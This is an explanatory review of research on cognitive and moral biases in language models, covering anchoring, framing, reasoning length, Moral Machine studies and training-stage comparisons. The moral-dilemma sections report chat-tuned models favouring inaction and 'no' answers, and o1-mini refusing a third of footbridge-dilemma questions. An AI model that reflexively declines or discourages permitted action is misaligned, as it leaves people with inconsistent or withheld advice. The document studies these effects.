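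More detailed prompts helped with some biases and made others worse. Availability bias is the tendency to judge an event likely because an example comes easily to mind, such as a friend's story about an emergency landing. The share of answers showing it fell from 28% with the barest prompts to 13% with the most detailed. But the share that blamed someone's character rather than their circumstances rose from 33% to 46%. Knipper and colleagues suspect that the extra details drew attention to the misleading parts of the scenario.

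Scores also change when the question comes later in a conversation. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, placed items from Malberg's battery after a message from a user. Even a neutral message increased the average absolute score in seven of eight models, by between 0.019 and 0.086. In the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, it reduced the score by 0.101. Anchoring barely changed. When the user's message was biased, the models were no more likely to show that bias than a different one, so they do not seem to have copied the user's particular mistake.

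### Whether more reasoning reduces bias

Some psychologists attribute biases to fast, intuitive thinking, which slower deliberation can correct. If the intermediate steps that reasoning models write out work like human deliberation, writing more of them should reduce bias. Kraishan tested this prediction with 30 items from Malberg's battery, five for each of six biases. The six were anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias (in this battery, discounting arguments against a decision already made) and escalation of commitment (sticking with a failing course of action).

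The seven models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Qwen. Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a similar model that did not reason at length or, for GPT-5.1, with the same model with reasoning turned off. The reasoning models ran with limits of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 reasoning tokens, though two of them could not run at 0. At each setting, a model answered each version of each item ten times, at a sampling temperature of 1. The experiment took 12,350 calls.

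The limits were a poor guide to how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an average of 437, 575 and 620 tokens at the three higher limits, while GPT-5.1 used about 117 at all of them. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the 1,024-token limit in 79% of calls, and the Qwen3 reasoning model did so in 52%. Kraishan therefore analysed the number of tokens each model actually used.

More reasoning had no reliable benefit. The average size of the bias was 0.031 higher in the reasoning models than in their comparison models, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference. Nor did the bias reliably shrink in any model as the number of reasoning tokens increased. The results for the six biases, averaged over models and settings, were:

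| Bias | Mean signed score | 95% interval | p value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 | .197 |
| Confirmation | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 | .256 |

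Anchoring was the only bias in the human direction, and it appeared in all seven models. Framing was reliably reversed. Escalation, confirmation and loss aversion also had negative averages in every model, but with five items per bias these reversals were not statistically reliable. The 35 results for each bias are not independent, because all seven models answered the same five questions and one odd question can affect them all.

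Kraishan also tried to reduce anchoring with an instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, less than a tenth of the effect, and the reduction was not quite significant (p = .057).

The study has other limits. All the items came from one battery, and no model averaged more than about 3,400 reasoning tokens on any item. GPT-5.1 never averaged more than 225, so its results mostly compare a little reasoning with none. The DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons each used two models with different parameters, so reasoning was not the only difference between them.

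The reversals need a further check, because Malberg and colleagues used the same battery and found framing and loss aversion clearly in the human direction. Kraishan suggests that the newer models, the choice of items or the repeated sampling could explain the disagreement. Different sign conventions could also explain it. The simplest form of Malberg's formula subtracts the treatment from the control, whereas Kraishan's subtracts the control from the treatment but uses the battery's k. If the analysis did not also change the sign of k, human-like shifts would come out negative. In the escalation test, for example, the control is the version in which the model itself made the earlier decision, which is the version that should show more bias.

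The anchoring scores could still have the right sign. The full form of Malberg's formula compares how far the two answers are from a reference value. If the reference is an anchor above both answers, the control's distance minus the treatment's distance equals the treatment answer minus the control answer, as in Kraishan's formula. Kraishan states that positive scores always indicate a bias in the human direction, but we can't tell from the formulas alone whether the analysis ensured this. Kraishan has released the code and data, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the reversal of framing is less secure than its p value suggests. The finding that reasoning did not reduce the biases does not depend on the sign.

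Other researchers have found less anchoring in reasoning models. According to Jhang's review, Huang and colleagues saw this in a panel of 11 models, and Takenami and colleagues saw it in price negotiations. But Lou and Sun found that stronger GPT models still followed anchors when prompted to think step by step or to ignore the number.

The results of Knipper and colleagues suggest that the benefit of reasoning depends on the task. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, which builds on Qwen, gave biased answers to 13.5% of the framing prompts, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. For anchoring, the rates were almost identical, at 27.2% and 27.7%. A model can solve the framing problem about the two surgeons by converting a mortality rate into a survival rate, but no such calculation gives a correct marketing budget in the anchoring problem, so more reasoning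 doesn't help. This would explain Kraishan's result for anchoring, though not the improvement in price negotiations.

Jhang tested a different remedy, asking models for five estimates at once, with weights, and taking the weighted average. The reason was that averaging two guesses by the same person can be more accurate than using one. One question was how likely it is that a keen birdwatcher drives a truck for a living and belongs to a birdwatching club. A direct request gave 2%, while the weighted average of five estimates between 0.5% and 5% was 1.925%.

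The remedy did little good. Of Jhang's 45 preregistered tests, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction, and only one effect, an increase in error, exceeded the smallest size Jhang had set as worth caring about. A later experiment tested the request for weights separately from their use in the average. The request raised three kinds of error by between 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points, whereas applying the weights to estimates the model had already given changed the errors by less than 0.07 points. Having the model work through the arithmetic in a few short steps brought errors close to their minimum. Jhang adds that misleading context can still affect a model whose arithmetic is near-perfect.

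### Famous vignettes and new ones

Many of these experiments may only test a model's memory, because textbooks contain both the typical mistake and the solution. One way to check is to reword a famous problem. Chadimová and colleagues replaced the trigger words in a modified Linda problem with meaningless strings, and Jhang reports that the models then made the error less often. This suggests that the models had reacted to particular words, but it does not prove that they had memorised the problem. Replacing words like "feminist" also removes the stereotype that tempts people into the error, so people might do better on the new version too.

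New items are a better test than the original vignettes, which a model may have memorized. Malberg et al. and Knipper et al. both created new scenarios and still found biases, so memory of particular vignettes can't be the whole explanation. However, their scenarios follow the structure of the old experiments. A model may have read many descriptions of anchoring experiments, in which people are asked whether a quantity is higher or lower than a given number before they estimate it, and may have learned how people respond.

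New items can also end up in training data once they are published. Malberg and colleagues put their battery online in 2024 and asked others not to train models on it. The models in Kraishan's study came out in 2025 or later, so they may have been trained on some of the items anyway.

Translating the tasks is another way to check whether models rely on existing text, because far more text is available in English than in Hebrew. Grander and colleagues gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini tasks on availability and confirmation bias in English, Hebrew and Russian, and compared the models' 1,521 answers with 507 from people. The models did better than people on a task with strict logical rules, but made human-like errors on tasks that invite a mental shortcut. The results varied across languages and models. We would expect this if the models relied on text that is more common in some languages, but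 the translations may also have made some tasks easier.

Newer models may have largely overcome the Linda fallacy. In a study by Imannezhad and colleagues that Jhang reviews, GPT-5 violated the conjunction rule in 18.8% of its judgements, compared with 58.5% for people. Telling whether models have improved or just memorised the answers would require unpublished problems and human answers to them.

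### When a departure from the norm is reasonable

Another objection is that some of these biases aren't errors. The philosopher David Thorstad belongs to a tradition that studies how agents with limited time and knowledge should reason. Some of its members accuse psychologists of a "bias bias", a tendency to see bias where there is none. In *Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Thorstad (2024) defends models against three accusations of bias, which concern the influence of background knowledge on conditional reasoning, availability bias in extracting drug interactions from text, and anchoring in computer code.

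Thorstad defends language models against some charges of bias, but accepts that the framing effect is a genuine and undesirable bias in them. In a classic framing experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, a disease will probably kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. Most people choose the first. When the same programmes are described as 400 people dying for certain or a two-in-three chance that all 600 die, most choose the second. Talboy and Fuller found a similar reversal in language models.

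We have to judge the other tests case by case. In one example from Knipper and colleagues, one of two people is an electrician and the other a therapist. The first wears overalls and boots, the second dress trousers and a shirt. Knipper and colleagues count a model as biased if it picks the second person as the therapist, because they regard both people as equally likely. But electricians wear overalls more often than therapists do, so by Bayes' rule the clothes are evidence of who is the therapist. The second person is therefore the better guess, though it would be a mistake to treat that guess as certain.

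A similar problem affects *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026), a large study that gave 82 models an imaginary vote in which everyone alive chooses A or B. Those who choose A always survive, while those who choose B die if too few others choose it. The models chose B in 4.3% of trials when the prompt emphasised the danger to the individual, and in 68.8% when it emphasised that everyone would survive if most people chose B.

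Wang and Zhang consider the two versions logically equivalent, but the second never states outright that those who choose A are safe. The value of voting for B also depends on what others do, and a voter might assume that everyone is reading the same prompt. In that case, a description that emphasises saving everyone is a reason to expect more votes for B. The models may still have responded only to the wording. The study had no human participants, so we don't know whether people would have responded the same way.

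In *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) object more generally to removing biases. Most people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate, although the rates are equivalent. The researchers point out that a physician may choose the wording based on the available alternatives, so it may help patients decide. They conclude that whether a bias is useful depends on the context, and that developers who remove it are deciding which outcomes are desirable.

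This argument is strongest when the person asking chose the wording or the number for a reason. For example, the 87% in the marketing question could be a hint about what is normal, like the anchors in some experiments with people.

The argument doesn't justify a model's choice of the surgeon with the 83% success rate. That surgeon loses 17 of every 100 patients, and the other loses 11. The model has both figures, the prompt describes the surgeons as equally qualified, and hardly anyone's values would favour six more deaths.

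Dentella and colleagues are still right that a less biased model need not make better decisions, but there is a simpler reason than the ones they give. Malberg's random program had almost no bias on the signed score, but it would choose the worse surgeon half the time.

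## Experiments with moral dilemmas

People disagree about moral standards, so researchers who give dilemmas to models check whether a model's answer changes when the dilemma is reworded, or compare it with people's answers. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) did both in the four studies reported in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*.

### Inaction and "no"

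In the first study, a representative US sample of 285 people and four chat models judged 22 dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) lists the models as GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct. Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, that set the best overall outcome against a moral rule. The other nine were collective action problems, in which self-interest conflicts with the good of a group, as when a household decides whether to save water during a drought.

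The models were more altruistic than the participants in the collective action problems. In the moral dilemmas they usually endorsed inaction, and their omission bias was stronger than people's. This preference for inaction seems to explain much of their altruism. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it required none, such as when it meant staying in a hated job that helps many people.

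In the second study, with 474 participants, Cheung and colleagues reworded the dilemmas. The omission bias appeared again, and most models also showed a new bias towards answering "no", so their advice changed with the wording of the question. People did not show this bias. The third study, with 491 participants, found both biases again in everyday conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where users ask strangers to judge their behaviour. 404 Media puts the average gap between "yes" and "no" at 4.6 percentage points in people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points in the four models. The researchers preregistered both studies, recording their plans in advance.

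To find the source of the biases, the fourth study compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, a version trained further as a chatbot, and Centaur, which was trained further on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

### One dilemma in four wordings

404 Media illustrates the tendency to answer "no" with the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. One user might ask whether to leave the call to help, and another whether to stay on the call rather than help. A model that answers "no" to both gives them opposite advice about the same situation.

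A preference for inaction would produce a different pattern, because staying on the call is the passive option under either wording. To separate the two biases from each other and from a wish to help, we can add a situation in which the call has not started and you are already sitting with your roommate.

| Situation | Question | Prefers inaction | Tends to say "no" | Wants to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
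| On the call | Do you leave the call to help? | No | No | Yes |
| On the call | Do you stay on the call? | Yes | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you go to the call? | No | No | No |
| With the roommate | Do you stay and help? | Yes | No | Yes |

Real models give more mixed answers. Suppose a model says "yes" 30% of the time when asked whether to leave the call and 40% of the time when asked whether to stay. It then recommends leaving in 30% of its answers to the first question and 60% to the second. A researcher who asked only the first question would conclude that the model usually puts work before friends.

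### Why simple copying is not enough

If the models had simply copied people, they should have answered roughly as people did. A low sampling temperature can exaggerate a preference that most writers share, so it might explain why the omission bias was stronger in the models. It does not explain the "no" tendency well, because the participants had no clear preference for "no" that a low temperature could exaggerate.

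The base model lacked the chatbot version's strong biases, which is another problem for the copying account. Cheung and colleagues conclude that both biases probably come from fine-tuning models for use as chatbots. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and a base model that processed the questions poorly might answer almost at random, which would hide any bias.

Copying may still play a part, since chatbot training also draws on people's answers and preferences. Dolan quotes Maier as saying that people's ratings of answers are not enough to detect biases of this kind. This may be because a rater usually sees a question in only one wording. A cautious "no" may look sensible in either wording, and the contradiction appears only when someone compares the two answers.

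### When a preference for inaction is an error

Utilitarians consider omission bias a mistake because they judge acts by their outcomes, but deontologists do not always agree, because they think some acts are wrong even when they lead to the best outcome. Deontologists can defend inaction on these grounds only if acting would break a moral rule, and Dolan reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break one. For example, a duty not to harm people does not justify staying on a call while a roommate needs help.

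Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, try to measure the preference for inaction without deciding which outcome is right. In one scenario, you have hit a deer with your car and badly injured it. In the first version, a friend will euthanise the deer if you say so. In the second, the friend will euthanise it unless you intervene. The model has to say whether you should tell the friend to go ahead in the first version, and whether you should stop them in the second. Answering "no" both times leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. Lee and colleagues count this as omission bias, and answering "yes" both times as action bias.

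They started with 657 pairs of this kind and had a language model answer each one from the perspective of five moral theories: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, care ethics and contractualism. They kept the 218 pairs on which at least two of the theories consistently favoured opposite outcomes. Eight other models then answered these pairs without an assigned theory. The rate of omission bias ranged from 55% for Gemma-3-12B to 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, though Gemini said "yes" to both questions in 22.7% of cases. In each of the three families with a smaller and a larger model, the larger one had the lower rate. For example, the rate for Llama 3.1 was 49.1% with 8 billion parameters and 11% with 70 billion.

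The average rate was about 30% on the selected pairs but 17% on a random sample from the full set, so the benchmark deliberately overrepresents cases that provoke the bias. The benchmark also can't distinguish a preference for inaction from a tendency to say "no", because "no" means inaction in both versions. It asks the equivalents of the first and third questions in the roommate example, but not the second and fourth.

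Answering "no" to both questions about the deer can also be consistent. Someone who finds both outcomes acceptable has no reason to interfere in either version. The two answers reveal a bias only if the model should prefer one of the outcomes, and the five theories disagree about whether it should.

Lee and colleagues also tried four ways of prompting the models to reason. Asking for a moral principle before the answer and asking for ordinary step-by-step reasoning both reduced the average rate of omission bias. Having the model argue against its first answer increased the rate, perhaps because the model had already answered "no" and then rationalised that answer. Even the prompts that reduced omission bias made "yes" to both questions more common, so they partly replaced one bias with another.

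### What pulls a model towards "no"

When a prompt ends with "answer yes or no", a "no" is at once a particular word, the last option on the page, and a rejection of what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) separates these three factors using twenty established dilemmas, some from the study by Cheung and colleagues. Ten newer models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families gave 1.35 million answers.

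The method starts with pairs of opposite questions, such as whether the model approves of a course of action and whether it opposes it. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the course when "yes" endorses it, and p₋ the probability when "no" does. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance on the course of action, and b is the bias from the answer format, with negative values meaning a bias towards "no". For the invented model in the roommate example, p₊ is 0.3 and p₋ is 0.6, so z is −0.1, a slight preference for staying on the call, and b is −0.3, a bias towards "no".

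Swapping the printed order of "yes" and "no" then separates b into a part due to the position and a part due to the word. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning, b was −0.91, close to the largest possible value, with −0.70 due to the word and −0.21 due to the position. With reasoning turned on, b moved 0.70 closer to zero.

Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B to test whether a model favours a word or the verdict it expresses. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Luna had looked almost unbiased in the ordinary test (b = −0.08), but with the neutral labels it showed a bias of 0.42 towards the affirmative verdict. A bias towards the word "no" may have cancelled this out in the ordinary test. The "no" tendency of the 2024 models is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and a score near zero can result from two opposing biases.

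The effect was strongest on dilemmas where the model had only a slight preference between the options. Almost any model will look consistent on a test made up mostly of easy cases.

### The Moral Machine

In a larger group of studies, researchers ask models whose lives to save. The Moral Machine experiment, which Awad and colleagues designed to measure public opinion, concerns a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In a typical scenario, the car can drive on and kill three elderly pedestrians crossing on a red signal, or swerve into a barrier and kill the two adults and the boy inside. The scenarios vary in nine respects: the potential victims' species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, whether they are obeying the law, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the car has to swerve to spare them.

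The researchers summarise each preference as an average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For age it is

AMCE = P(spared | young) − P(spared | elderly)

averaged over the other features of the scenarios. If a model spares the younger group 70% of the time and the older group 30% of the time, the effect is 0.4. A computer program assigns the features at random, so the lawfulness or gender of the victims should not distort the effect of age.

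Takemoto wrote a program that generates many such scenarios, and gave them to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. According to Oh and Demberg's summary of the results in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (2025), most of the models favoured humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones. People have the same preferences, but the models were less compromising. Unlike people, all the models except Llama 2 preferred to spare the less fit.

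A follow-up, *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2025), tested 52 models on 5,000 to 50,000 scenarios each. It treated the nine effects as coordinates and calculated each model's distance from the human averages. Commercial models and open models with more than 10 billion parameters were relatively close to people, and among open models the distance shrank with size. But many models exaggerated human preferences. The effect for sparing humans over pets was above 0.9 in the GPT-4 versions, compared with 0.6 in people. For sparing pedestrians over passengers, it was 0.5 in the GPT-4 versions and 0.1 in people.

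Newer versions did not consistently match human preferences more closely. Early releases of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers by 0.7, and a later one favoured pedestrians by the same amount. The reason for this reversal is unclear from the results.

### How two letters reversed the results

Oh and Demberg repeated Takemoto's experiment with Llama 2 and 50,000 scenarios and got nearly identical results. Then they changed only the labels of the two options, from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This almost entirely reversed the model's preferences, and it nearly always chose (B) or failed to give a valid answer. When they kept the original labels but listed "Case 2" first, the model strongly preferred "Case 1", whatever that case contained.

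They also found that Takemoto's program had distributed the features unevenly between the two labels. If the younger group is in the second option in 60% of scenarios, a model that always spares whoever is in the second option will spare the young 60% of the time and the elderly 40%. This gives an effect of 0.2, even though the model ignores age. In a balanced set the effect would be zero. The imbalance probably helps explain why the preferences reversed when the model kept choosing (B), since with balanced scenarios they should have mostly disappeared.

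Oh and Demberg conclude that earlier claims about the moral judgements of models cannot be upheld, which is clearly right for the Llama 2 results. They also report that some models no longer had significant preferences on several features when the scenarios were balanced, and that small changes to the prompt altered the preferences of every model tested. The same models were accurate in simpler scenarios without a dilemma, so the problem was not a general failure to understand the task.

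The study of 52 models used the "Case" labels and the earlier method of generating scenarios, so its smaller effects need checking too. Its largest effects are harder to attribute to position alone. An effect of 0.9 would require humans to be in the favoured position in 95% of the scenarios that contrast them with pets, and the model to choose that position every time.

In a sound design, researchers put each group in each position and under each label equally often. They ask whether a course of action is right as often as they ask whether it is wrong, and they vary which outcome will occur if nobody acts. These four factors have two values each, so every dilemma needs 16 versions. Researchers should also report how often the verdict changed between versions, because the average effect could be zero if a model always chooses (B) or if it has no preference between the groups.

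Refusals can also bias the results. About a fifth of Llama 2's answers in the replication were invalid, and the analysis excluded them. If a model refuses more often when one of the groups includes children, the remaining answers underrepresent those scenarios.

Another solution is to omit the labels. Huang had models state a decision in their own words and used a second model to classify it. Two classifiers agreed on 99.3% of the answers, and the resulting stances had a median correlation of 0.87 with the models' ratings on numerical scales.

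The same precautions apply to dilemmas about protected attributes, characteristics such as race or sex that discrimination law covers. Xu, Zhu and Yan, in *Bias in Decision-Making for AI’s Ethical Dilemmas*, gave nine models 50,400 trials with single attributes and combinations of them, and found significant biases. The study distinguishes protective from harmful scenarios, which can help separate favouritism from response bias. A model that favours a group should choose it for protection but not for harm, whereas one that tends to pick a particular label will choose it in both. But the study used only four scenarios, and repeating them thousands of times measures bias precisely in those four without showing that the results hold in others.

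*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) examines whether gender differences in models' moral judgements reflect a human tendency or are artefacts of the models. In the Moral Machine scenarios, people slightly prefer to spare women, with an effect of 0.1, while the GPT-4 versions had an effect of 0.4. The models seem to have exaggerated a human tendency, if the effect remains after balancing.

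### Whether newer models are more utilitarian

*Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* (Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl, 2025) compared two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini, on two well-known moral dilemmas. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. In the footbridge dilemma, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Each model answered each question 1,000 times.

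GPT-4o answered "yes" to pulling the lever 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini 99.2%. GPT-4o never answered "yes" to pushing the man. o1-mini did so 40.1% of the time and refused to answer in another third of cases, probably because of restrictions on violent content. Excluding the refusals, about 60% of o1-mini's answers were "yes".

The difference is very large, but in each dilemma "yes" was both the active option and the utilitarian one. The newer model may have been more utilitarian, less biased towards inaction or less inclined to say "no". Asking "Should I leave the lever alone?" would have helped to distinguish these explanations. The prompts also began with "You know the Trolley Problem" or its footbridge equivalent instead of describing the dilemmas, so they relied on what the models had learned about two of the most discussed cases in philosophy. Pfeffer and colleagues acknowledge that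 they tested no other dilemmas or wordings.

In *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning*, Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet a wider range of cases, using 12 scenarios from earlier studies of Iranian participants. In one, a hospital director must decide whether to take their own son off a ventilator to save five other patients. They found no general utilitarian tendency, as both models gave utilitarian answers to some scenarios and deontological answers to others. This counts against the idea that models simply add up lives, but the study did not compare successive versions, so it doesn't show whether newer models are more utilitarian.

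### A model's verdict and its predictions about people

A model could correctly predict that most people would refuse to push the man and still recommend pushing him. A survey can show whether the prediction is right, but the recommendation is not wrong just because most people disagree with it. Cheung and colleagues asked models both to emulate people's decisions and to advise on them, and the two tasks call for different standards. If a model prefers inaction more strongly than people do, that is an error when it is emulating them, but we need a moral argument to call the same preference an error in its advice.

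Moral Machine studies can blur this distinction. Bin Ahmad and Takemoto ask models for a verdict on which case is better, but score the answers by their distance from human preferences. Participants in the original experiment preferred to spare people of higher social status (an effect of about 0.3) and physically fit people (about 0.2). A model with a perfect score would reproduce both preferences, which many people would call moral biases.

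A model's predictions can misrepresent what a group of people values. Atari and colleagues studied whether models stereotype the moral values of different cultures, as people do, and PsyPost describes the result as a key blind spot. Atari is concerned that such errors could influence research and decisions without anyone noticing. Most of the text that models learn from comes from Western societies, so under the copying account we would expect larger errors about people elsewhere, whose values may appear in that text mainly through outsiders' descriptions.

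A researcher can measure such an error by asking a model how the average person in a country would answer a question about values, then subtracting the actual survey average from the model's prediction. If people there rate the importance of respecting authority at 3.2 out of 5 on average, and the model predicts 4.4, it has overestimated by 1.2 points. This error doesn't measure how much importance the model's own advice gives to authority. It may not reflect a stereotype, because a model that favours high numbers would overestimate every country. A stereotype would appear as differences between countries that remain after subtracting the model's average error across all of them.

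## Comparisons of models at different stages of training

A test of a finished chatbot can reveal a bias but not which stage of training produced it. Researchers therefore compare models from different stages, and some begin with the statistics of the text itself.

### Associations in the text

In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan (2017) looked for human associations in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. A program computes these lists by analyzing which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, so words that occur in similar contexts, such as "tulip" and "daffodil", get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated.

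The researchers modelled their measure on the Implicit Association Test, in which people sort words by pressing keys. Most people sort faster when flowers share a key with pleasant words than when insects do. Embeddings have no reaction times, so Caliskan and colleagues used similarity instead. For each word w,

s(w) = average similarity of w to pleasant words − average similarity of w to unpleasant words

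Suppose "rose" has average similarities of 0.40 and 0.15, and "wasp" has 0.10 and 0.30. Then s, the first average minus the second, is 0.25 for "rose" and −0.20 for "wasp". The effect size is the average s of the flower words minus the average s of the insect words, divided by the standard deviation of s across both groups. To check that a difference was not due to chance, the researchers compared it with the differences from other ways of dividing the same words into two groups.

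In the embeddings, flowers were closer to pleasant words than insects were, which matches the associations people make. Typical European American names were also closer to pleasant words than typical African American names were, and women's names were closer to words about family than men's names were. The program learned these associations only from which words occur together.

An association can accurately reflect the labour market. Caliskan and colleagues also found that occupations whose names were closer to female words tended to employ a larger share of women. Such an association leads to bias if, for example, a system uses it to rank two equally qualified applicants. An embedding does not rank applicants, so this work shows that the text contains what a model would need to learn a stereotype, but not whether a model will act on it.

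### Models trained only on old text

If models take their attitudes from text, a model trained only on old text should express old attitudes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) trained models from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. When prompted with "The Jewish question in Galicia", a small model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a stock figure in the hostile writing of the period. A larger model imitated a demographic report and invented the figures, giving 700,000 foreign Jews and 82,000 Jews in the whole province three lines apart. After a neutral opening for a news item, the larger model wrote a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. So the prejudice can be elicited, but two samples are too few to show how often it appears unprompted.

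Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained Talkie, a much larger model of this kind with 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1930. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had it complete sentences on contested moral questions. Its completions described the death penalty for murder and spanking a child who misbehaves as justifiable, and marriage between people of different races as "unsuccessful, because differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage".

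The copying account predicts these answers, but they are single completions from an experiment with another purpose. Yakura and colleagues were testing whether contact with such a model changes how people today see the past, and they found that it made participants less inclined to think that morals have declined. They warn that talking to Talkie does not establish what people in 1930 believed. Checking its answers against those beliefs would be hard, since regular opinion polls with representative samples only began in the 1930s. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models meant to represent the past, adds that the written record is a biased sample of past behaviour, and that a model of old texts may not capture how their writers thought.

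That last problem matters less for the copying account than for historians. If the account is right, a model will resemble its training text, so answers that matched the newspapers of the 1920s but not the views of most of their readers would still support it.

Historical models could also help test whether modern models show anchoring because their training text describes anchoring experiments. The base version of Talkie was trained on text from before 1930, which can't include Tversky and Kahneman's wheel of fortune experiment. If it showed anchoring, the effect would have to come from ordinary writing or from the way the model computes its answers.

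### Swapping the instruction data

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky made a more controlled comparison using two modern base models with public training data, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. Each already had a well-known instruction-tuned version. OLMo's developers had tuned it on Tulu-2, a curated set of conversations between users and assistants, and T5's developers had used Flan, which combines more than a thousand language tasks in a question-and-answer format.

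The researchers first measured how much bias scores vary by chance. They fine-tuned each model on its usual data three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the training examples and the starting values of some parameters. They then tested the models for 32 biases, 30 of them with Malberg's battery. On average, the bias scores varied slightly more between seeds than scores on the subject areas of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did.

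Individual biases could vary widely with the random seed used in training. OLMo's status quo bias after training on Tulu-2 was −0.53 with one seed, −0.44 with another and 0.27 with the third. T5, trained on the same data, had anchoring scores of 0.28, 0.29 and −0.01, although its three versions had almost the same overall accuracy on MMLU (48%, 46% and 47%). Researchers who test a commercial model see the result of only one such run, so even a score based on thousands of questions may be a poor predictor of what another run of the same training recipe would produce.

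Itzhak and colleagues then swapped the instruction datasets, fine-tuning OLMo on Flan and T5 on Tulu-2, again with three seeds each. This gave four combinations of model and dataset, which let them check whether biases were more similar between models with the same base model or between models with the same instruction data.

The averages over seeds for three of the biases show what the comparison looks like:

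| Bias | OLMo, Tulu-2 | OLMo, Flan | T5, Tulu-2 | T5, Flan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.20 | −0.23 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Negativity | −0.20 | 0.28 | −0.19 | 0.09 |

Belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, follows the base model almost exactly. Negativity bias, the tendency to give more weight to negative information, follows the instruction data, though its scores varied a lot between random seeds.

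To compare all the biases at once, Itzhak and colleagues treated each model's 32 scores as the coordinates of a point, which they call a bias vector. They grouped the points by base model and then by instruction data, and measured how well each grouping separated them. One measure was the silhouette score. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its group and b its average distance to those in the other group. The score is

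(b − a) / max(a, b)

averaged over all points. It is close to 1 for tight, well-separated groups and close to 0 when they overlap.

| Grouping | Silhouette score | Mean distance within groups | Mean distance between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| By base model | 0.104 | 1.183 | 1.327 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 1.235 | 1.282 |
| Random | 0.014 | 1.253 | 1.267 |

Grouping the models by base model gave a higher silhouette score than grouping them by instruction data, and only the base-model score was significantly better than chance. When the researchers used a separate score for each of the 200 scenarios per bias, grouping by instruction data also became significant, but grouping by base model still scored higher (0.066 against 0.034). An algorithm that sorted the models into two groups without knowing their origin split them by base model, with two exceptions.

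Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of cognitive biases and that instruction tuning makes only minor adjustments. They have good evidence that pretraining matters more than instruction tuning, but the clusters are loose. Models with the same base were only about 11% closer together than models with different bases, and the figure for models with the same instruction data was about 4%.

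The training method may also have exaggerated the influence of pretraining. To save computing time, the researchers used low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a much smaller set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged, and they cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They checked that their models gained at least 85% as much on MMLU as the originals had, but some biases were much weaker. The original Flan-T5 scored 0.50 for belief bias on valid arguments, while their version averaged 0.10. For in-group bias, the tendency to favour one's own group, the scores were 0.90 and 0.19. If lighter training changes biases less, it will understate the effect of the instruction data.

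A replication partly answers this objection. It used six models that other researchers had fully fine-tuned from Llama2-7B or Mistral-7B, on either Tulu-2 or a set of chatbot conversations called ShareGPT. These models also clustered by base model. However, six models is a small sample, and all the models in the study are small by current standards.

The swap also can't show that the pretraining text is responsible, because OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as text, and the label "pretraining" covers both. Separating the two would require pretraining the same architecture on different text, which Itzhak and colleagues considered too expensive.

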